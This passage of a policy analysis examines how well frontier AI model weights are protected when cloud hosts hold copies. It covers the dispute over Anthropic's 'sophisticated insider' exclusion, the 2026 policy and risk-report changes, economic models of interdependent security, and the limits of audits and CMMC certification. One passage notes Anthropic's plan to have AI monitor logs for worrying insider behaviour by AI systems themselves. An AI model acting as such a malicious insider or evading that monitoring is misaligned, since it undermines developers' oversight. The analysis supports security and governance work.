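| Who is a "sophisticated insider" | Host's technician bribed by a criminal gang | Host's executive who orders a theft |
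|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems (Habryka) | Anthropic has promised to stop them | Anthropic has promised to stop them |
| Anyone with access to the systems (the footnote's definition, if "insider" includes partners) | Probably excluded | Excluded, if the executive can get access |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's explanation) | Anthropic has promised to stop them, unless they have that authority | Anthropic has promised to stop them, unless they have that authority |

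The middle reading puts Habryka's case out of scope, but it may exclude a great many people from the attackers Anthropic has promised to stop. Karnofsky's explanation excludes few people, so most of a host's staff remain among those attackers. Habryka pointed this out and repeated his charge that Anthropic was in violation. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the machines but have no authorised access to the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them, though he was not confident of this. He also objected that Habryka had misdescribed parts of his view, and noted that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

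Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading, and Karnofsky remained unconvinced. On the 2025 text Habryka has the better case, because every nearby phrase refers to employees. The footnote would have caused little trouble if Anthropic had owned its data centres. Almost everyone with access to the machines would then have worked for Anthropic, so "employees" and "people with access to the systems" would have described much the same group. Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft owned the machines, the footnote could mean either that Anthropic had to defend against those companies or that it had exempted itself from doing so.

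A different commenter in the thread raised another problem with the exclusion. Criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If the exclusion covers a large share of technical employees, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime without also protecting itself against attacks through their accounts. The policy excludes theft by "insider compromise" when a state is behind it, but has no stated rule for when a gang steals or buys an excluded insider's access. Hosts add more such accounts, and Anthropic does not manage them all.

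### How RAND and CISA use the word

CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, and its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff. So Karnofsky was right that security specialists do not use the word only for employees. But the definition concerns one organisation and its own resources. A host's technician is an insider at the host, which authorised their access. Whether the same person is also an insider at the developer depends on whether a rented server counts as the developer's resource, which CISA's definition does not specify.

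CISA and Anthropic also use the word "insider" for different purposes. CISA identifies insiders so that organisations will screen them, watch for warning signs and limit the damage they can do. If a repair worker counts as an insider, the organisation should take more of these precautions with them. Anthropic used the category for people it did not undertake to stop, so a broader definition of "insider" weakened its commitment.

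RAND's use of "insider" is less clear. Someone in the thread found a passage in *Securing AI Model Weights* that gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests that there are others. Almost everywhere else, the report mentions only employees. The ambiguity matters less on RAND's scale, because SL3 is meant to stop both insiders and industrial spies. A host's engineer who steals weights for the host's management belongs to one group or the other, so a developer claiming SL3 has to defend against that engineer either way. Anthropic promised less than SL3 on this point because it left out insiders with access.

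### What Anthropic changed in 2026

During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, and that he had come to doubt whether it should include so much specific detail. Habryka had suggested three remedies, in descending order of preference: an explicit exception for the major compute providers, a word other than "insider", or at least a definition of the term.

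Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, adopted none of them. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that SL4 security is now one of those recommendations, and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not implement the required measures.

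The policy's main passage on insiders covers companies whose AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research. It recommends that such a company make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. The company would probably need controls on "employees and contractors", up to and including its chief executive. This is far stricter than the 2025 footnote, and the phrase "other insiders" shows that the term now covers more than employees. But the controls are meant to stop people from getting round the company's internal rules on using its models, and a technician who removes a memory module from a server is not using the model.

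Anthropic has also extended the word "insider" to its own models. It plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Whether an Amazon engineer counts as an insider remains open.

Another sentence in the same recommendation may matter more to hosts, because it calls for security strong enough to withstand the most capable plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, while companies inside it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models, so they could presumably join. Anthropic could then leave them off its list of attackers because they had accepted common rules, which is a better reason than calling their executives insiders. Anthropic would still need evidence that they were following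 the rules. In version 3.4, it left both passages unchanged and did not name any cloud host.

Anthropic now describes its current protections in its risk reports. The *Risk Report* of February 2026 repeats most of the earlier scope. Anthropic aims to stop most non-state attackers, including those engaged in corporate espionage, and "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders remain excluded. The definition still depends on access to systems that process the weights, but no longer on the words "internal employees", and the appendices on protection levels and weight security do not otherwise say who is an insider. Karnofsky's original reading is therefore easier to defend than it was in 2025, though Anthropic does not say that it intended this.

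Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders also changed. In 2025 it wrote that its models did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them, and against the most capable states, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

The February report names the hosts only in an inventory of models. It lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as places where customers can use Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model. It also lists Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Users of Claude Gov need at least a Secret clearance, but the inventory gives no requirement for the people who maintain the machines.

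The appendix on weight security counts physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among six categories of threat. Of the ten controls it describes, several apply to Anthropic's own people and equipment:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages may log in to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved network locations, even if the password is valid.
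- Storage rules stop anyone from writing weights to places outside Anthropic's security perimeter.

These measures make a stolen Anthropic login much less useful, but they would do little against someone who reads a server's memory without logging in. The storage rules rely on the cloud companies' own tools for enforcement, which is sensible against most thieves but not against the companies that run the tools. Anthropic removed some material from this part of the report for public safety, so it may have undisclosed protections.

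The next risk report appeared on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the same exclusions in it, and an admission that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic's report again lists ten controls, with caveats to six of them that Anthropic redacted without saying which six. It also warns that there are more places to attack as new compute comes online at providers of "uneven security maturity". This warning is the closest Anthropic has come to conceding Habryka's premise that security depends partly on the host. It is compatible with Clinton's statement that the same requirements apply everywhere, because providers can differ in how well they meet them.

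The stakes have risen since Karnofsky wrote that the threat might matter more with more capable models. ai.rud.is reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, so a thief who took Fable 5 at any host running it would also have Mythos 5. In its 2025 argument about weapons, Anthropic assumed that serious harm would require many people to have an unguarded model. That assumption is weaker for hacking, where one well-organised group with a single copy could attack many targets.

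A developer could avoid most of the confusion by specifying the people and the attack it means instead of calling partners' staff "insiders". For example, it might commit to stopping theft by a host's technicians acting alone or for criminals, but say that it cannot stop a theft ordered by the host's management. Customers and regulators would then know which risk remained, and the developer could write the protections against theft by technicians into its contract with the host.

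## How risk grows with each partner, and who bears the cost of a theft

Protecting weights against a host's technicians costs money. Under a simple rule from research on security strategy, the owner should spend no more on protection than its expected loss (assumption 3). Assumption 4 is that the loss from a theft falls mostly on the owner. The rule works reasonably well for a developer that keeps its weights in its own data centre. When a host also has a copy, the developer's risk depends partly on what the host spends on security, and the host may have little to lose from a theft.

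### The chance of a breach somewhere

Suppose each site that holds the weights has some chance p of a breach in a given year. The site escapes with probability 1 − p. If breaches at different sites are independent, the chance that every site escapes is the product of these numbers, and the chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

There is no public record of thefts from which to estimate p, so these yearly risks are only illustrative.

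| Sites holding a copy | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| One at 1% | 1% |
| Five at 1% | 4.9% |
| Four at 1% and one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Fifty at 1% | 39.5% |

In the third case, halving the risk at all four good sites lowers the total only to 11.8%, while bringing the bad site up to the standard of the others lowers it to 4.9%. That supports Habryka's premise that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The weights can also be less secure than any one host, since fifty good sites together are riskier than one bad one. Removing the weights from thirty of forty equally good sites would cut the overall risk from 33.1% to 9.6%.

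However, breaches at different sites are rarely independent. A cloud company runs many data centres with the same administrators and management software, so a thief who takes over one account may reach all of them. Suppose the fifty sites belonged to five companies, and each company had a 1% chance of a breach that reached all ten of its sites. The overall risk of a theft would then be 4.9%, compared with 39.5% if the sites were independent. Each theft would be no more damaging, because a developer loses no more from ten stolen copies than from one. But a company's central controls are a more valuable target than any single building, so the chance of a company-wide breach may well be above 1%.

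Shared software adds a risk that a developer cannot reduce by dropping sites. If every site runs the same program to serve the model, and that program has a 2% yearly chance of a flaw that lets a thief in, the total yearly risk is 6.8% for five sites and 3% for one, and it cannot fall below 2% however few sites there are.

The formula also treats breaches as accidents, but a thief chooses a target. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) give the example of a household that installs a burglar alarm and puts up a sign, which sends the burglar to a neighbour. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds that this effect can lead defenders to overspend as each tries to be a less attractive target than the others. But if a developer's strong defences lead a thief to steal a copy of the same weights from a weaker host, the developer still loses its secret.

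### Whether protection pays when a partner has none

Economists use the term interdependent security when one organisation's risk depends on what others spend on protection. Kunreuther and Heal's main example is airline baggage. The bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

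In the two-firm model, each firm decides whether to pay c for protection against a loss of L. An unprotected firm has a chance p of causing itself the loss and a chance q of passing it to the other firm. Protection removes a firm's own p but not the q that comes from its partner.

If the partner has protection, a firm can pay c or accept an expected loss of pL. Protection therefore pays if c < pL.

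If the partner has none, a protected firm expects to lose c + qL. An unprotected firm expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL, where the factor 1 − p appears because a second disaster adds nothing to the first. Protection pays if

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q). This is a lower limit than pL, because protection buys less when some of the danger comes from elsewhere.

The table shows each firm's expected yearly cost, with a developer and a host as the model's two firms. It uses L = 100, p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and c = 19, a scaled-down variant of Kunreuther and Heal's example. At these values the two limits are 20 and 18, and c lies between them.

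| | Host protects its copy | Host does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer protects its copy | 19 each | Developer 29, host 20 |
| Developer does not | Developer 20, host 29 | 28 each |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its decision alone. If both protect, a firm that stopped would pay 20 instead of 19, and if neither does, a firm that started would pay 29 instead of 28. Each firm would save 9 if both went from not protecting to protecting, but neither wants to start alone.

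Additional partners can make this much worse. Kunreuther and Heal contrast airlines, where a bomb explodes only once, with computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. In the network version with n firms, the most a firm would pay for protection when no other firm has it is pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With the same numbers, that amount is 18 for two firms, 13.1 for five, 7.7 for ten and about 0.1 for fifty. Weights resemble the network more than the airline, since a theft from any host exposes the developer's secret everywhere.

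In this model, a developer might want confidential computing even if it trusted the host, because hardware that kept the weights unreadable would lower q. If q fell from 10% to 1%, the lower limit in the two-firm example would rise from 18 to 19.8, and the developer would gain by spending 19 to secure its own copy whatever the host did.

Firms can also reach the better outcome by agreement. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that do not. Developers could similarly agree to withhold weights from hosts below a certain standard. Most later models assume each firm acts alone, but *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) starts from the observation that firms can and do secure themselves jointly. A developer and its host already have a contract, so they are better placed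 to cooperate than two airlines that only exchange passengers.

### When the host bears only part of the loss

Kunreuther and Heal assume that both firms stand to lose the same amount. That is doubtful for a developer and its host, because the developer owns the weights. To illustrate, we can extend their model so that the host bears only a share s of L. The host will then pay for protection only if c < spL when the developer is protected, or c < spL(1 − q) when the developer is not.

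| Host's share of the loss | Most it would spend if the developer protects | Most it would spend if the developer does not | Extra it would have to lose after a theft to justify spending 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | None |
| 50% | 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 | 85 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 94 |

If protection costs 19, the host stops paying for it once its share of the loss falls below 95%. With its partner unprotected, the most the developer would spend drops to 18, so it stops too. Both stop only because the example's numbers are close to these limits, and at a cost of 10 the developer would keep paying alone. Whatever the numbers, the most the host will spend falls in proportion to its share of the loss, so a host that bears a tenth of the loss will spend at most a tenth of what it would if it bore all of it.

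The developer could pay for the host's protection. Suppose the host's copy is as easy to steal as the developer's, so that q is also 0.2. An unprotected host then costs a protected developer 20 a year in expected losses. If the host will spend 2 of its own money, the developer gains by contributing the other 17. Assumption 3 therefore has to change at least enough to let the developer's budget cover other companies' buildings as well as its own. The developer's money protects the weights only if the host uses it to hire guards.

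### Weakest links and strongest walls

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's walls to illustrate three ways people's efforts can combine to protect something. In the total-effort case, everybody works on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work. In the weakest-link case, the wall has sections of different heights, and attackers climb the lowest. In the best-shot case, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

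Separate copies of the weights are closest to the weakest-link case if the thief can tell which site is weakest. If thieves try sites at random, or several thieves try different sites, the multi-site formula fits better, and the risk is higher than that of the weakest site alone.

Other parts of the defence fit the total-effort and best-shot patterns better. When a developer and a host both look for bugs in the program that serves the model, each bug either one finds makes the program safer, which is roughly total effort. Limits on outgoing data are closer to best shot. If the developer's software allows one gigabyte a day to leave and the host's network allows ten, a thief who has to get past both can take only one gigabyte a day. A partner's weakness therefore does less damage when a thief must defeat both companies' defences than when the thief can steal either company's copy.

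Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is. If a developer is willing to make an effort of 10 and the host only 3, both will settle at 3 or below, because effort beyond the host's level does not make the system more reliable. Adding parties with different costs reduces reliability, since each new party may be the least willing yet. Adding identical parties makes no difference in Varian's model, although it does in the multi-site formula.

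Varian also adds an attacker to a simpler version of the model. If the defender's costs are lower relative to its potential gains than the attacker's are, the attacker gives up. If they are higher, the defender has to work as hard as it can and the attacker keeps trying. A host that bears a small share of the loss gains little from each dollar it spends on protection, while a state may value the weights as highly as the developer does, so the comparison could favour the attacker.

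Varian argues that making the host pay for any theft does not solve the weakest-link problem, because a fully compensated developer has no reason to take care. He recommends a negligence rule instead, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls short of it pays the other's losses. This supports writing specific security measures into the contract, as advocates of a common standard propose. The approach works only if someone can establish afterwards what each company did.

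### Contracts when either side can cut corners

A developer and a host usually share the work of protecting a copy of the weights, and either can do less than it should without the other noticing. Economists call this double moral hazard.

Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, studied companies that hire a security provider. Under the usual contract, the provider refunds some money to the client after a breach. They proved that no such refund can make both sides take the right amount of care. Adding a further loss or a payment to an outsider after a breach does not solve this problem either, and the problem can get worse when one client's security benefits others.

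If a breach causes a loss of 100 and the provider refunds the client 60, the provider will act as though a breach costs 60, and the client will act as though it costs 40. A larger refund makes the provider more careful and the client less so. For both to take full care, each would have to face the entire 100, but a contract between two parties can only move money from one to the other.

Lee and colleagues propose a contract between the provider and at least two of its clients, with payments among all of them after a breach. In their model, this leads everyone to take the right amount of care, and the payments stay easy to calculate as more clients join. But a cloud company that hosts a developer's weights may also host its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sign a common contract with the cloud company, agree to payments that depend on each other's breaches, and tell each other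 about those breaches. They seem unlikely to agree to this soon.

Payment also depends on somebody discovering the breach. *Outsourcing Information Security* shows that a provider hired both to prevent and to detect breaches has a significant disincentive to put effort into detection. A host that guards the machines and keeps the only logs is in much the same position, because looking harder can only increase what it has to pay. Hiring a different company to detect breaches helps, although this creates its own conflicts of interest. The host's disincentive is a good reason for a developer to receive its own copy of the logs as they are written.

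### What the host would pay

Amazon's published cloud terms would leave a developer with very little compensation for stolen weights. In its customer agreement, updated in June 2026, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but gives no warranty that the content will be secure. Three terms then limit what either company owes the other:

- Neither is liable for "the value of your content".
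- Neither is liable for lost profits, revenue, customers or goodwill.
- Any remaining liability cannot exceed what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months.

Under the published terms, Anthropic could not claim the value of stolen weights, so the size of the liability cap, which is based on fees, would hardly matter. The cap would be low for a start-up that pays Amazon $2 million a year, but it is less of a concern for a large developer. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years to April 2036. That averages $11 billion a year, far more than the training costs RAND cited for 2023 models. The agreement preserves any liability that the law does not let a company limit, which in many places includes deliberate wrongdoing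 but not necessarily careless security.

A customer as large as Anthropic presumably negotiates its own terms, and these may be much better, but the contracts it has made public don't show whether they are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 documents attached to Anthropic's stock market filing and found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out. Rijo lists financing agreements with Amazon and Google and a chip lease, but no contract for hosting Claude.

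However large the compensation, the developer could collect it only by proving where the thief got the weights. Kunreuther and Heal raise this objection to liability in general, noting that investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag. Weights are harder to trace because every host has the same files, unless the developer has made each copy slightly different. In the illustration above, a host that bears a tenth of the loss would spend 19 on protection if it had to pay an extra 85 after a theft. If the developer could prove the host's responsibility in only one theft in four, the payment would have to be 340 to have the same effect, which is more than three times the loss.

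Insurance has similar problems. Kunreuther and Heal show that when two firms have separate insurers, each firm may get too small a discount for protecting itself, because its insurer still has to cover losses that come from the other firm. In their example, the discount would be 18, but protection costs 19. A single insurer could require both firms to invest and offer each a discount of 20, but it would need to be able to pay claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning covers more than theft, but a stolen model could lead to such an incident.

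### Losses outside the contract

So far L has included only the two companies' losses. According to Nolan, Anthropic's filing also warns that people could misuse its models to write malware and attack infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. After a theft, the victims of such attacks would have no contract with the developer or the host.

Suppose a theft causes losses of 100 to the developer and 900 to everyone else. With p at 0.2, preventing it is worth up to 200 a year to society. Under the rule in assumption 3, the developer would spend at most 20 a year on prevention, and a host with a tenth of the developer's loss would spend at most 2. Better cooperation between the two would not close this gap, because even a contract that perfectly served both companies would leave out the 900 lost by others. Kunreuther and Heal make the same argument for building codes,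 since an owner deciding whether to strengthen a building may ignore the harm its collapse would do to the neighbourhood. Statutory duties could make the companies take account of such losses, if regulators can check compliance.

The yearly calculation is also misleading because nobody can recall stolen weights. Five sites with a yearly risk of 1% each have a 22% chance of at least one breach over five years. A company that loses some stock to thieves each year can adjust its budget as it learns, but a developer learns from a theft only after the secret has gone. This is a reason to add hosts slowly. A developer that delays a new host by six months to check its security loses six months of sales there, but if it goes ahead without checking and the host is careless, withdrawing the weights will not help once a thief has them.

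However, a stolen model may lose most of its commercial value within a year or two as better ones appear. The developer's own loss would then be smaller and easier to estimate than the cost of training might suggest. Harm to outsiders may not shrink as quickly, because an old model that can find software flaws can still be used to attack any hospital or water company that hasn't fixed them. Assumption 4 is therefore least accurate for the models that would be most dangerous if stolen.

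### Hosts that are both investors and rivals

Amazon and Google have more at stake in Anthropic's security than an ordinary host. Lichtenberg reports that after Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the offer price, these holdings were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. If a theft reduced Anthropic's share price by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion and Google about $15 billion. Amazon's loss would exceed Anthropic's minimum payments to it in an average year.

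These sums are large, but the host's decision depends on the share of the loss it bears. Amazon bears less than 15% of any fall in Anthropic's value, and in the two-firm example a host with that share would spend at most 2.9 on protection that costs 19. Neither company can use its stake to vote for better security at Anthropic, because both stakes are in non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main holders of such shares are "strategic business partners".

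Competition could offset even that. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's description of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses that might buy Claude. If a theft reduced Anthropic's value by $100, Google's stake would lose about $13. If Gemini then gained more than $13 in value from customers who left Claude, Google would gain overall, before counting any damage to its reputation.

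A host's financial interest in preventing a theft could therefore be weaker than its stake suggests, though this does not mean that Google would welcome one. Habryka thought a host was unlikely to steal the weights itself, but the problem does not depend on that. A manager who turns down a request for extra guards commits no crime and may never think about the effect on a competitor.

### Whether reputation is enough

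The best reply is that a host has much more to lose than its contract with one developer. Banks, hospitals and governments keep their own secrets on the same clouds, and they would notice if someone stole Claude's weights. For a host worth $2 trillion, a 1% fall in market value, the low end of what Schinagl and Shahim reported after breaches, would be a loss of $20 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of security. In the two-firm illustration, a host with a tenth of the developer's loss needed to lose an extra 85 to justify protection. Damage to its reputation could easily cause that loss, even without a lawsuit.

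The host also wants the developer's future business. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, in addition to its commitment to Amazon. Cloud companies also keep a fee when they sell Claude to their own customers. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the hosts would lose a lot if Anthropic withdrew.

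However, that figure shows how hard it would be for Anthropic to leave. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic owes Amazon and Google their minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". Unless the contracts release it after a security failure, Anthropic would still have to pay a careless host after removing its weights. A developer's threat to withdraw would be more effective before it signed such a commitment, or when the contract came up for renewal.

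The damage to a host's reputation also depends on whether people find out that it was responsible. If nobody could tell which host had leaked a copy, the damage would be spread across all of them. Customers would probably forgive some failures too. A bank might leave a cloud company that let a criminal gang bribe a technician, but it would have less reason to leave one that lost a rival's model to a major state's best hackers, since few other hosts could have stopped them.

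The reputation argument is therefore strongest for defences that protect all of a host's customers, such as staff screening, secure hypervisors and guarded buildings. The host has good reason to pay for these whatever share of a developer's loss it bears. It has much less reason to pay for measures that protect only one developer's weights, such as the separate room and hardware limit on outgoing data that RAND adds at SL4. A developer that wants these should expect to pay for them itself, and to tie the payments to inspections rather than wait for a theft to reveal that the host had neglected them.

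## Whether contracts, audits and laws can verify a partner's security

A developer that pays a host for extra protection needs a way to know that the protection exists. The research on security strategy treats this as routine and assumes that the owner sets the policy, outside labour follows it (assumption 1), and the owner audits the result (assumption 5). In practice, customers mostly rely on five kinds of evidence, and the supplier writes or commissions most of it. This evidence can identify careless organisations, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against a state's hackers or the supplier's own management.

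### What each kind of evidence covers

| Evidence | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's own account of its controls | Whatever the supplier doesn't know or won't admit |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the controls that management listed worked over some months | Systems outside the chosen scope, and managers who conspire to evade controls |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the organisation has a system for finding and treating security risks | How well any particular control resists an attack |
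| Outside security rating | Faults visible from the internet, such as out-of-date software | Staff, buildings and internal networks |
| Penetration test | Whether hired experts can break in, within agreed limits | Attackers with more time and money, and usually bribery |

Accountants write SOC 2 reports, using criteria set by their American professional body. The supplier's management describes its system and lists its controls, and the accountant tests a sample of them. The report records any failures, so the pages after the opening opinion are worth reading. The report may also exclude the supplier's own suppliers. Under the carve-out method, a host can name its data centre's landlord but omit the landlord's controls, so the developer would need a second report to learn how the landlord controls entry to the building.

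An organisation seeking ISO 27001 certification chooses which part of its business the certificate will cover, assesses its own risks and explains which of the 93 listed controls it has adopted. Two companies can hold the same certificate with very different defences, because each decides how much risk to accept. A host might reasonably accept the risk that its senior managers will steal from a customer, since no customer has ever accused them of theft.

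A penetration test is the only one of the five that involves attacking the supplier. Five testers working for three weeks do 15 person-weeks of work, whereas the 1,000-person attacker in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft would do about 3,500 times as much in a year. If the testers fail to get in, that doesn't show that such an attacker would also fail.

Sampling also limits what an audit can find. Suppose an auditor checks 25 of the 10,000 entries in a door log. If 10% of the entries are wrong, the auditor has a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 22%. If the only false entry is the one that hides a theft, the chance is 0.25%. If somebody has deleted a visit from the log, an auditor sampling from that log cannot select it.

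### Whether the evidence predicts breaches

The best evidence concerns faults visible from outside an organisation. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) describes a program trained on 258 such signs, including misconfigured servers and outgoing spam, and tested against more than 1,000 reported incidents. The program identified 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not.

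That result is impressive for a method that needs no help from the supplier, but it is less useful for choosing among suppliers than it seems. If 20 of 1,000 suppliers will have an incident this year, the program would flag 18 of them along with 98 others, so only about one in six flagged suppliers would have an incident. The list of incidents also included only those that became public. A technician who quietly copied weights from a server would leave no trace in the signs or the list.

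Certificates for basic security may also help against common attacks. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference must exist because careful organisations are more likely to join. A frontier developer's hosts almost certainly already have the scheme's five basic controls, such as prompt software updates.

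Some evidence suggests that security investments help less when they are compelled. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that American healthcare organisations that invested before an incident had fewer later failures than those that invested afterwards, but the advantage was smaller when an outside requirement had forced the investment. A host that adds a control only because a contract requires it may likewise benefit less than one that wanted it anyway.

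These studies, together with Slapnicar and colleagues' survey of 53 experts, suggest that checks can distinguish better suppliers from worse ones. They don't show that a supplier with a good score would stop a state-backed group or a host's own executive.

### Flow-down clauses in US defence contracting

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has tested flow-down clauses the longest. It buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The department's clause on sensitive but unclassified information has required contractors to meet 110 security requirements since 2016, but for years the department mostly accepted contractors' word that they met them.

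In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, including basic ones such as multi-factor authentication and strong passwords. The contract clause had not ensured the security it described, even though the department was the most important customer for many of these companies.

The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mainly adds checks on requirements that already applied. After complaints about cost and complexity, it simplified the scheme to three levels.

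| CMMC level | Information covered | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an accredited firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

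Contractors at all three levels must also affirm each year that they still comply. The department itself does the assessments for the most critical information. It requires private assessment firms to pass a government assessment before they can certify anyone else.

The scheme also strengthened the flow-down clause. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that if the main contract requires an assessment by an outside firm, subcontractors that handle the sensitive information need one too. A main contractor would therefore no longer have to judge whether a subcontractor's claims were true itself.

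The difficulty was finding enough assessors. The department expected 35% of its contractors to need an outside assessment, which is about 70,000 companies, or more than 23,000 a year. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors. Only 290 of the assessors were qualified to lead an assessment, so each of them would have had to handle about 80 companies a year. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme. By mid-2026 only 1,042 companies had a Level 2 certificate, according to *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, a count by the IT vendor Infonaligy based on the accreditation body's data.

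The first phase, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Outside certification was due to start a year later, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors still had to protect the information and assess themselves, and the government could still assess selected companies. A companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside certification requirements from solicitations, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

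People disagree about whether certification itself was the expensive part. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration put the cost of certification as high as $593,800 for a small firm. The higher figure may include the cost of installing the controls as well as proving that they work. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). However, Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, notes that respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation. Much of that is the cost of meeting requirements that contractors had already accepted.

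Self-assessment has not become obviously more reliable since 2019. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as the scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found a similar pattern in two industry surveys. Companies that sell compliance services ran both surveys, so they had a reason to publicise doubt, but the results fit what the Inspector General found in 2019.

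*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) argued against loosening the standard. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants a scheme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, including clearer guidance for assessors and perhaps a narrower restart of outside certification. The department had not approved any of them when Hive Systems wrote at the end of the month. It still relied largely on contractors to assess themselves ten years after it introduced the 110 requirements.

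The department has one advantage that a developer lacks. A contractor that knowingly lies about its security may break the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* notes that the Justice Department has won settlements from some contractors that did. Whistleblowers can bring such cases themselves and receive a share of the money recovered. A developer could sue a dishonest host for fraud or breach of contract, but the host's staff would have much less reason to report the dishonesty. The developer could write rewards for tip-offs into the contract, much as software companies offer rewards for reporting bugs.

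### What a developer can inspect in a host's building

A developer has far fewer partners to check than the Pentagon. An assessment costs about $118,000 at the Pentagon's highest estimate, a tiny fraction of the $11 billion a year, on average, that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. A developer could send inspectors to every important site several times a year. The obstacles are getting access to the sites and knowing whether to believe what the inspectors see.

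Cloud providers don't usually let customers into their data centres. Amazon has long told customers that it does not offer tours, because a visit would expose other customers' equipment, and it points them to an auditor's SOC report instead. That is a fair reason, since letting in every customer that asked would put more strangers near the servers. But the German bank that inspects Amazon, Google and Microsoft could insist on access because its regulator required it.

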